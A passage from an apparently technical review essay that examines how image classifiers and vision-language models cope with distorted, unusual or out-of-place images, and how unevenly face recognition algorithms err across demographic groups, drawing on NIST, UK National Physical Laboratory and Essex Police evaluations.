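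The design of the network seems to matter less. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) expanded their earlier test to 17,649 images. The test changes one thing at a time, such as an object's pose or the weather. They found no significant difference between convolutional networks, such as ResNet50, and the newer transformers. Digitally altering the training images helped only slightly and sometimes made performance worse.

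These results support a modified version of the data explanation, in which the variety of the images matters and their number alone does little. However, a little narrow training can remove some of the benefit. When OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet using 16 labelled examples per category, the adapted version was as accurate on ImageNet as the original but less robust elsewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis that used computer-rendered scenes, similarly reports that further training on ImageNet's labels often made broadly trained models depend more on the background. The shortcut explanation predicts this, because the background still helps to predict ImageNet's labels, however much the model learned beforehand.

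### Had the models already seen the test?

The 400 million web images used to train CLIP probably include sketches and blurred photographs, and perhaps copies of the test pictures. CLIP may therefore have done well on the tests only because it had trained on the same or similar images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP succeeded because its training data contained near-copies of the test images. They removed every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images were, then trained CLIP models on the rest. Accuracy did not fall significantly, so near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

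But a training set without near-copies of a test sketch can still contain thousands of other sketches. The same group examined this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) by training about 28 CLIP models on different parts of LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) summarise this line of work in *LAION-C*, saying that tests based on a change of style overlap with LAION and are not really new to models trained on it. They make the same objection to ImageNet-C, an older test of digital distortions, because they easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures in LAION. The best models also now score so high on ImageNet-C that it hardly separates them.

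Broad training is still a reasonable remedy, since training on images that include fog can help a classifier cope with fog. But a high score on an old test is weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle conditions that are rare even on the web.

Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, another changes the brightness of its squares in a checkerboard pattern, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other images. Classifiers had to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bird or boat. Nineteen students did the same task in a darkened room, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives the overall score on LAION-C and the scores for three of the distortions.

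| Model or person | LAION-C | Mosaic | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 29.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 35.7% |

EVA-G, a very large network trained on a broad set of images, beat the best person by 12 points. It led this ResNet50 by less than nine points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but by almost 48 points on LAION-C. The LAION-C distortions were new to it, so familiarity with the test cannot explain most of that gain. This is the best evidence that broad training teaches a network something more general than how to handle known distortions.

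At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models get their high scores by guessing the label from the bits of background that remain. The models and the students also tended to get different pictures wrong. So a model can outperform people on distorted images while depending on the background more than people do. The background is still a useful clue when random stickers hide the object, but it would be misleading in a picture of a cow on a beach.

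### Animals in the wrong place

ImageNet-A and similar tests often use pictures chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that such tests make CLIP look more robust than it is, because CLIP may have learned different shortcuts from those classifiers. They built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs of 45 kinds of animal on the nature app iNaturalist, some in common surroundings and others in rarer ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the set, gives polar bears on grass as an example of rarer surroundings.

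Every CLIP model lost more than five points in the rarer surroundings, according to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet classifiers were less affected. However, the split between easy and hard surroundings was based on CLIP's own accuracy, so the test was bound to be harder for CLIP, just as ImageNet-A is for ResNet50. The comparison therefore isn't good evidence that broad training made the problem worse. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the effect.

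It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* isolated the animals from their surroundings. For two of the CLIP models, gaps of about 6 and 10 points hardly changed, so the animals themselves must have been harder to recognise in the second group of photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined which parts of each picture most influenced a smaller CLIP model. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The paper attributed only 6.7% of the errors to the background and 60.4% to confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

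That method probably understates the role of the background. If jaguar and cheetah are almost equally likely answers, a slight influence from the background can decide between them, even though the animal still dominates the measurement. Agarwal and colleagues changed the background directly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place the object in 20 different settings. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses of more than 50 points for some categories and almost none for others. Some of that loss may come from flaws in the edited pictures.

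On Waterbirds, a test with birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). A ResNet50 trained on the test's skewed training pictures scored around 60% on its worst group, so CLIP did somewhat better without having trained on them. But the 18-point gap suggests that training on 400 million images did not remove CLIP's reliance on the background. The paper's own model, CLIPpy, was less affected by the background despite training on only 12 million images, which suggests that the training method matters too.

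Models have had even more trouble with objects from different parts of the world. Richards and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 models on two collections of household photographs, including Dollar Street, the set DeVries and colleagues had used. As models improved on ImageNet, the gaps in accuracy between world regions grew, because accuracy rose more in regions where it was already high. In early experiments, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures removed most of the gap. This result favours the data explanation, but it also means that a web-sized training set did not provide enough variety by itself.

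### Vision-language models in 2026

Chatbots that accept pictures combine an image network with a language model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with downloadable weights from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They altered the pictures in 133 ways and asked the models multiple-choice questions about them. The figures below are for nine of the models on MMBench, a general test of picture understanding. Their average accuracy was 88% with the original picture and about 41% with no picture.

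| Change to the picture | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Much darker | 1.6 points |
| Colours removed | 3.2 points |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 points |
| Slight "glass" blur, which shuffles nearby pixels | 8.1 points |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 points |
| Turned upside down | 10.3 points |

Resampling, in which software changes a picture's resolution, did the most harm. At its strongest, it lowered the worst-affected model's score by 34 points. How bad a picture looks to a person was therefore a poor guide to how much it would harm the model's performance. An app that resizes images carelessly could cause more errors than a dim room would, although ImageNet-ES showed that digital darkening only partly imitates real low light. Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models do worse because they divide an image into patches and these changes disturb the pattern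 inside each patch.

Some of the drop in performance on mirrored and colour-inverted pictures may come from wrong official answers rather than a failure of vision. The questions and answers stayed the same, so the official answer could be wrong for the altered picture if a question asked which object was on the left or what colour something was.

Larger models were not always more reliable. InternVL3.5-14B lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 9.0% of the 133 settings, while Qwen3-VL-4B, which has less than a third as many parameters, lost that much in 3.8%.

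Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on harder material, including ImageNet-A and photographs of objects with a misleading word attached. SigLIP2 did best in nearly all the classification tests. The worst results often came from versions of CLIP given extra training to resist deliberate attacks. That training had made them worse at handling other kinds of disturbance, and they averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words, below ordinary CLIP on both.

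Relying on words in the picture is a shortcut that older classifiers' training did little to encourage. On the web, text in a picture often names what the picture shows, so a model trained on images and captions learns to read it. The model can then mistake a cat for a dog if the picture includes a label with the word "dog". *From What to How* (2025) compares CLIP with simpler classifiers and finds the same trade-off. CLIP was less easily misled by things that merely tend to appear with an object, but more easily misled by text in the picture and by ambiguous names such as "crane". Larger versions of CLIP did better overall.

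For the last part of the audit, Jia and colleagues used an image generator and repeatedly refined its instructions to produce animals that classifiers get wrong. One instruction was for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. Choosing among ten animals, CLIP scored 38.3% on the resulting pictures. Because these pictures, like those in ImageNet-A, were selected to cause errors, the score measures how badly a model can fail and is weak evidence of how often it would fail on ordinary photographs.

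### Objects in unusual poses

Unusual viewpoints are hard to cover with training data, because even the web has few pictures of a bus from below. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that one of the best networks was trained on 300 million images, and that collecting images of objects in unusual poses on anything like that scale is impractical.

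In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object upright and at odd angles, with no background. People and models chose between two names for each picture. Because the pictures of each object differed only in rotation, only rotation could explain a difference in accuracy between poses.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
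|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 0.15 seconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the image-only networks' 67.1% was only 17.1 points better than chance. The most robust of them, SWAG, had trained on 3.6 billion images but scored only 70.1%. The test was somewhat unfair to networks, because about half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. But on the other half, the five networks averaged only 80.0%, while people were nearly perfect.

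Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people, so the task is not beyond neural networks. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini did well because it had trained on more suitable pictures or because it could use the two names to reconsider what it saw, as people can. People needed time to do well, and when they saw a rotated object for only 0.04 seconds, they were about as inaccurate as the networks, though they got different pictures wrong. The networks tended to rely on details. For example, they all called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people saw from its overall shape that it could not be one.

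These chatbots date from 2024, and later ones have improved at some related tasks. *VISTA* (2026) showed models several views of household appliances and their parts and asked which side was the front. GPT-4o was right 55.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 92.7%, though on only 68 items. Leinberger found that DINOv2 and DINOv3, networks that learn from large numbers of unlabelled pictures, did far better on rendered objects than ResNet50, but all the models still had trouble with objects seen from directly above.

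Judging how a view has changed is harder than naming the object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 54.4% over eight tasks about whether and how far an object had turned, only six points more than GPT-4o. These results suggest that some models learn how objects look from many sides without learning much about their three-dimensional shape, as Alcorn and colleagues suspected of an older classifier. They are not direct evidence about recognition, because a model could name a car correctly from every side and still fail these tasks.

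*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether larger models are better at recognising a scene from a new viewpoint. Its 16 models had to pick out a scene from similar ones, shown from either the same viewpoint or a new one. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time from the same viewpoint but only 31% of the time from a new one, where guessing would give 25%. Among models with downloadable weights, which ranged from 1 billion to 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size from the same viewpoint but stayed close to chance from a new one. When the viewpoint turned by 135 degrees, the 16 models together were right only 15% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so something in the wrong pictures must have led the models to choose them. Some models could do the task when the wrong scenes differed more from the right one. Accuracy rose from 39% to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 31% to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

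## Do the most accurate face recognition systems still make unequal errors?

Vendors and their trade bodies say that the best face recognition algorithms now make so few errors that differences between groups hardly matter. Critics reply that the gaps remain despite the gains in accuracy. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), by NIST, the US agency that tests these algorithms, supports part of each claim. It describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says their errors are generally spread unevenly across groups, with more false positives for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young. It also notes exceptions and says some developers have worked on the problem since 2019.

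One of those developers, Idemia, announced in August 2026 that its newest algorithm had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with a database of 12 million people, and was "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). Being in the top tier means that the algorithm's gap between groups is small compared with other companies' gaps, but it may still have one.

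### Small rates and large ratios

The Security Industry Association cites a NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These rates were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, which must therefore have been 0.01%. The association points out that none of the three rates is above 0.1%. That is a reasonable defence for a phone or passport gate, which makes one comparison at a time.

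The argument is much weaker for searches. Grother (2026), lead author on NIST's 2019 report, gives the example in the talk *Face Recognition* of a casino that compares its visitors with photographs of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, 10,000 visitors a day would set off about five false alarms. At the rates in the association's example, the casino would wrongly flag about 39% of Black women and 5% of white men. A real casino would choose a much stricter threshold, but if the ratio between the two groups' false match rates stayed the same, Black women would still get about ten times as many false alarms as white men. Raising the threshold tends to increase that ratio.

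Öztürk and colleagues explain that ratios also have a weakness. If the lowest group's rate is close to zero, a few chance errors can change the ratio enormously, and if the rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. NIST therefore also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (for four groups, the fourth root of their product). Suppose four groups have false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in a million. The highest is 8 times the lowest and 2.8 times the geometric mean. If the lowest rate falls to 0.1 in a million and the others stay the same, the first ratio rises to 80 and the second only to 5.0. No group is worse off after this change, so a large ratio between the highest and lowest rates should be read alongside the rates themselves.

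### NIST's search results

In its current search test, NIST uses good-quality portraits to search a database of border photographs of about 350,000 adults. It groups people by sex and by whether they were born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. For each algorithm it sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false candidate, then applies that threshold to everyone.

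With one algorithm, roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women returned a false candidate, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. Part of this gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so each search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances to find a lookalike. After adjusting for group size, the rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high. For West African women, the same adjustment makes the gap larger. In one example from NIST, their rate per search was 19 times that of Eastern European women, but the database held only 10,675 West African women, so their rate per comparison was about 50 times as high.

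NIST also gives an example of an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Such algorithms seem to be a minority. In a chart of 38 search algorithms that Grother showed in June 2026, roughly 30 produced at least ten times as many false matches for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The chart is good evidence that the problem is common, but weaker evidence of how the latest algorithms perform, because it includes old and new versions from the same developers.

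A highly accurate algorithm can still have much higher error rates for some groups than others. Grother asks whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, and gives results for one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Its threshold should give about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons, but the rate was about 1 in 150 in the worst-affected group of women over 65. At a threshold with the same nominal rate, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 pairs (1.4%) of Nigerian women over 65, a difference of more than 200 times.

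These tests used good portraits, which some critics say are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts this but replies that false positives occur even with good pictures. It attributes the differences in false positive rates between groups to developers who have neither trained their algorithms on diverse faces nor trained them to equalise the rates.

NIST advises operators to set one threshold for everyone, strict enough for the group with the highest false positive rate. A mediocre algorithm would then miss many more true matches, but with a very good one, nearly all true matches score high enough to pass the strict threshold.

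### The Idemia algorithm and the British police

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes an algorithm of this second kind. The Home Office chose it for a new national service for searching police images. The laboratory tested it with the same 401 volunteers and database of about 180,000 images that it used to test the older Cognitec software.

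The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3981, and the highest score for a wrong candidate was 3051. At any threshold between the two, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the database and returned nobody in the 3,914 searches for people who were not in it. The laboratory called the algorithm equitable at these settings because it made no errors for any group. Differences between groups appeared only when the testers moved the threshold outside this range.

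| Threshold | Rate | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | FPIR | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 2212 | FPIR | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 3052 to 3981 | FPIR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3052 to 3981 | TPIR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7727 | TPIR | 90.2% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| 8640 | TPIR | 82.0% | 88.8% | 87.4% | 92.0% |

Idemia's software did much better than Cognitec's. Its FPIR for Black women was 3.8% when its overall rate was 2.0%, while Cognitec's was 9.9% when its overall rate was 2.7%. Both were tested on the same photographs, so the better results must come from the software.

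The table also suggests that the algorithm still finds some groups harder than others. At the threshold of 2010, Black women had nearly three times as many false candidates as White women. The laboratory did not find the differences by ethnicity and sex statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.068, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 7% of such tests. With only 60 Black women among the volunteers, the test could easily have missed a real difference at the usual 5% cut-off. At the strict threshold of 7727, the algorithm's success in finding the right person did differ significantly between Black women and Black men.

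The small number of volunteers also limits what we can conclude from the perfect scores. Even if 1 in 20 Black women would produce a false candidate at a given threshold, a random sample of 60 Black women would include no such woman about 5% of the time. The volunteers included one pair of identical twins, and comparisons between them scored as high as comparisons between two pictures of the same person. The laboratory excluded the comparisons between the twins from its analysis of false candidates.

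A larger database can also produce more false candidates. The overall FPIR fell from 5% to 1% between thresholds of 2010 and 2343. If it kept falling at that pace as the threshold rose, and grew in proportion to the number of images, a search of 19 million images, the size of the current Police National Database, would return a false candidate about 3% of the time at a threshold of 3052, 0.4% at 3500 and 0.04% at 3981. This is a rough extrapolation, and some search algorithms keep the rate steady as the database grows. But a threshold near the top of the "perfect" range is clearly safer than one near the bottom.

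As with the Cognitec software, though, a high threshold may miss true matches in poor police images. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A whole face on a security camera may be only 30 or 60 pixels wide, so the police cannot assume that a threshold of 3500 will also suit camera footage.

In its first summary, in December 2025, the Home Office said that the algorithm shows no significant demographic variation at some settings, and promised to monitor the service in use. By November 2026 it had dropped this caution. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a new algorithm for retrospective searches, presumably the same one, "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which forces can roll out from 2027. The laboratory's results support "highly accurate", but they support "without bias" only for good photographs,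 a database of 180,000 images and a threshold in the right range. Field trials are needed to show whether the results carry over to police work, which will also depend on the settings that the police choose.

### Surveillance images

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, November 2026) suggests that image quality could matter a great deal. Geradts tested one commercial system and seven open-source ones. Few collections have enough surveillance pictures of people from many backgrounds, so Geradts used image generators to create 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and rendered each in passport photographs, everyday scenes, security camera stills and video.

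On the passport photographs, error rates hardly differed between groups. On the camera stills and video, the systems falsely matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces two to three times as often as average, and European faces hardly ever. The groups' error rates fell in much the same order for every system.

The passport result seems to contradict NIST, which found large gaps in good portraits. This may be because Geradts removed artificial people whose passport photographs were too similar to someone else's. With one generator, this eliminated 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones. Lookalikes cause false matches, so a set without them will show few false matches in any group. The artificial photographs are therefore weak evidence that good pictures close the gap.

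Geradts also checked the results on BFW and RFW, two collections of real celebrity photographs from the web. The table shows each group's false match rate with six open-source systems, as a multiple of the average.

| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the lowest false match rate in both collections, BFW and RFW, but the order of the other groups differed. Black faces had a below-average rate in BFW and the highest rate in RFW. In BFW, the rate for women was 1.7 to 2.7 times the rate for men, depending on the system.

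The newest of the eight systems was the most accurate on everyday scenes and camera stills, but it had the largest differences between groups on video. Geradts concludes that forensic laboratories should not expect an upgrade to remove the gaps, and should test each new version separately. Correcting statistically for image quality, age, sex, glasses and similar factors reduced the effect of ancestry on the scores for pairs of different people only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations, so poor image quality does not explain most of the difference.

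In court, such a gap can make evidence seem stronger or weaker than it is. Forensic examiners convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the pictures show one person than if they show two. If the laboratory uses the same conversion for everybody, the ratios will be too high for a group in which pictures of different people tend to get high similarity scores. On the artificial faces, a shared conversion overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces by a factor of about 2.1, compared with the average group, and understated it for Northern European faces by a factor of about 2.6. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it roughly halved when Geradts used a different image generator. The effect went in the same direction on the real photographs, except that the results for Asian faces were mixed.

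### Brazilian politicians on video

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) tests for missed matches in difficult pictures. It took 547,519 face images from public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians and searched for each face among 70,861 official portraits. The politicians had declared their own race or colour when they registered as candidates, whereas most other test sets rely on labels that somebody else guessed from the picture. The candidates used the census categories, which include *parda*, a term that has no exact English equivalent and covers 45.3% of Brazil's population.

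The researchers sorted the images into easy, medium and hard, and tested one open-source model. The most similar portrait belonged to the right person for 99.97% of the easy images, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. The model was almost equally accurate for all groups on the easy and medium images. On the hard images, which made up 5% of the total, it correctly identified white politicians most often, then black and *parda* politicians, and yellow (the census term for people of East Asian descent) and indigenous politicians least often.

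But the team counted an image as hard if its similarity score against the person's own portrait was 0.30 or less, so a low success rate on hard images was almost guaranteed. Sorting images this way can also hide part of a gap between groups. If bad lighting pushed more of one group's images into the hard set, that group would do worse overall even if every group had the same success rate within each set. The order of the groups also changed in a second test, in which the right person might be missing from the database. Indigenous politicians had the best result in that test, which may reflect how few of them there are.

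The Brazilian results therefore fit NIST's view that missed matches depend heavily on the picture. They do not contradict NIST's finding about good portraits, because that finding concerns false matches.

### Vision-language models as face matchers

General vision-language models can also compare faces. Öztürk and colleagues gave nine small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, two pictures at a time and had them rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the pictures showed the same person. They compared the models by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. One model gave only two different scores, so they left it out.

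The best of the remaining eight models, FaceLLM-8B, is also the only one its developers had specialised in faces. Its equal error rate was 5.1% on the IJB-C benchmark and 29.5% on RFW, far worse than dedicated face recognition systems. The models had many more images per person to use on IJB-C, which provides about 20 pictures or video frames on average, compared with fewer than four on RFW. All eight models did worst on African faces on RFW, where FaceLLM-8B's rate was 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian ones. On IJB-C, the benchmark mentioned earlier, most of them did worst on white faces.

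Ovis1.5 scored as one of the fairest models on RFW, but its equal error rate was 49.2%, close to the 50% that random guessing would give. Its error rates were similar across groups because they were high for every group. A small gap between groups is useful only if the error rates are also low, so a buyer needs to see each group's rates as well as a fairness score.

### Does balanced training data help?

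Training on equal numbers of pictures from every group is the simplest remedy, but it did not produce equal accuracy for men and women when Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested it in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained networks 42 times, with seven mixes of male and female pictures, and tested them on three other collections. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, but that mix did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or overall. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) found that training only on African faces led to less racial bias than training on a racially balanced set.

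Training data still matter, since changing the mix clearly changed the results. But equal numbers are the right target only if every group is equally hard to learn from a given number of pictures, which may not be true. One group's pictures may vary more in hairstyle, make-up or light, or its faces may have fewer features that a network can easily use to tell people apart.

Hair is the best-documented example. Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, compared pictures of men and women in which the same amount of the face was visible. This removed much of the gap in missed matches, which had been more common for women. Bhatta and colleagues later confirmed this by balancing the pictures for hair. The amount of visible face did not explain why women also had a higher false match rate. Albiero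 and colleagues suggested that two women's faces are on average more alike than two men's.

That explanation is incomplete. False matches depend on how similar a network computes two faces to be, and another network may compute this differently, so an algorithm might have equal false match rates for men and women without losing accuracy. Some algorithms in NIST's tests have small gaps, which is evidence that a developer can do much better than the average.

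### Network design and score adjustment

Changing the design of the network is another possible remedy. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers usually start from a network designed for accuracy alone and then try to repair its bias. They instead had a computer search many designs and training settings for combinations that were both accurate and fair. On two large collections of celebrity faces, some of the resulting networks beat the standard designs and the usual repair methods on both accuracy and fairness. These results suggest that developers do not always have to give up accuracy to get smaller gaps. However, they come from academic benchmarks, and the leading vendors do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a vendor's good result comes from the network and how much from the data.

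In *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Kotwal and Marcel (2025) attribute the gaps to several causes, including training data, skin tone, image quality and the algorithm. That would explain why fixing one cause has often left part of the gap.

An operator who can change neither the data nor the network can still adjust the scores. Geradts tested a method that needs no labels for race or sex. The software compares the probe image with 600 other faces of mixed origin and takes the 100 highest scores. It then expresses the score that matters relative to those:

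adjusted score = (score − average of the 100) ÷ standard deviation of the 100

If a face tends to score high against strangers, the average of the 100 is high and the adjusted score falls. On the artificial video, the adjustment cut the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12 and reduced missed matches from 53% to 30%. On real faces that Geradts had degraded to security-camera quality, the ratio fell from between 3.2 and 3.9 to between 1.8 and 2.3, depending on the system.

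The method slightly widened the gap between women and men on BFW. On a small set of real surveillance photographs, it gave 4% to 7% of the pairs of different people a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly counts as evidence that they are the same person. A simpler version that uses all 600 scores worked well on those photographs and halved the gap between ancestry groups on RFW, but the highest group's false match rate was still four to nine times the lowest.

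## Do test results predict performance in the field?

The Idemia algorithm's perfect scores came from sharp photographs of 401 people, and the police will use it on worse pictures of many more people. A benchmark can show which program does better on images like those in the test, and how much accuracy changes with any condition that the test varies. It gives no error rate for conditions and groups missing from the test, and it seldom shows why a program failed. It also leaves out the people who choose the settings and act on the output.

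Essex, a county east of London, is one of the few places where tests of live facial recognition can be compared with results from the street. Two teams tested the county's software in 2025, and the police have published figures from dozens of deployments.

### Two tests of one company's software

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight and watchlists of about 2,000 people. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the force's early equality assessment relied entirely on tests of other algorithms. The force planned a match threshold of "0.6 or above", which Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* traces to a test of NEC's software. Each vendor scores similarity on its own scale, so a threshold that suits NEC's software may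 be wrong for Corsight's. The force actually used a threshold of 55 out of 100 and commissioned two tests of its own system.

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran the first in February 2025. They had 188 paid actors walk past the cameras on police vans in Chelmsford during live deployments. Because they knew which actors were on the watchlist, they could count the people the system missed as well as those it found. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups. Essex Police's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), puts the gap between Black and white people at about 10 percentage points.

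The second test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the software on recorded video of 401 people who each walked past police cameras about ten times. The table compares the two tests at a threshold of 55.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
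| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Place and date | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| People on the watchlist recognised | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black rate minus white rate | about 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Statistically significant | yes | no |

The laboratory's conditions were about as good as they can be on a street. All five days were bright and sunny, and the organisers asked participants not to look down at their phones. They took each participant's watchlist photograph on the day of the test, from the front and in even light. The light in Chelmsford in February was probably weaker. The Cambridge team may also have tested a different version of the software, since Jennings names the version only for the laboratory's test. Even in the laboratory's test, the share recognised ranged from 84.2% on one day to 93.3% on another.

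A check by the force gave a result closer to the Cambridge figure. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024, it reran the video with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The system had correctly found four people on the day, and it now flagged four more who appeared to be on the watchlist, though officers could not be sure. If they were, the system had missed half of the eight people at 55. In the laboratory's test, the system found only about 6% fewer people at 55 than at 40. Eight people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that the laboratory's figure of 89.3% is too high for Essex.

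### Do the tests disagree about race?

The two results on race conflict less than they seem to, because the same difference in scores could have produced both gaps, with worse conditions making the gap larger. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and that correct matches score a quarter of a standard deviation higher for Black people than for white people. If the system finds about half of the people on the watchlist, many scores lie near the threshold, and this difference produces a gap of 10 percentage points. If the system finds 88% of white people, fewer scores lie near the threshold, and the same difference produces a gap of about 4 points.

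The laboratory did find a gap between groups, although the overall difference was "not statistically significant". The software recognised Black men most often (94.3%) and white men least often (86.5%). The laboratory tested whether the six combinations of ethnicity and sex differed overall, and chance alone would produce at least that much variation in 15% of such tests. Comparing Black men directly with white men gives a gap of about three standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one in 400 tests. Choosing the highest and lowest groups after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but with a standard correction for all 15 possible pairs, the probability is about 4%, just under the usual limit of 5%.

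Location and weather may explain part of the gap the laboratory found. The system did best at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, recognising about 93% of participants, compared with about 87% on the other days. More Black participants attended that day than on any other. If half of all the Black participants and a quarter of the white ones had been there, and the system treated both groups alike on any given day, it would have recognised 90% of the Black participants and 88.5% of the white ones overall. That 1.5-point difference would account for about half of the 3.2-point gap. Uneven attendance could also hide a real difference in how well the software recognises each group.

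### Why correct matches can be unfair

The Cambridge gap concerns correct identifications, so the people it affects were on the watchlist. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes cameras set up as they were in Essex is more likely to be identified if Black, and that this warranted further investigation. If the system finds 50 of every 100 white people on the list, a gap of 10 percentage points means it finds 60 of every 100 Black people on the list. If equal numbers of listed people from each group walked past, the police would identify six Black people for every five white people.

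Watchlists can also include missing people at risk, and a lower recognition rate disadvantages them. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider such differences, whichever group benefits. Wilding and Booth mention heavy training on Black faces as one possible cause of the differences.

The Cambridge team suggested lowering the threshold, and the laboratory's results show what effect this would have. The last column gives the false alert rate scaled down to a watchlist of 1,800, close to the size Essex uses.

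| Threshold | Black men recognised | White men recognised | False alerts, Black women, list of 180,000 | False alerts, Black women, list of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.6% | 94.1% | 10.2% | 1 in 980 |
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.7% | 1 in 3,700 |
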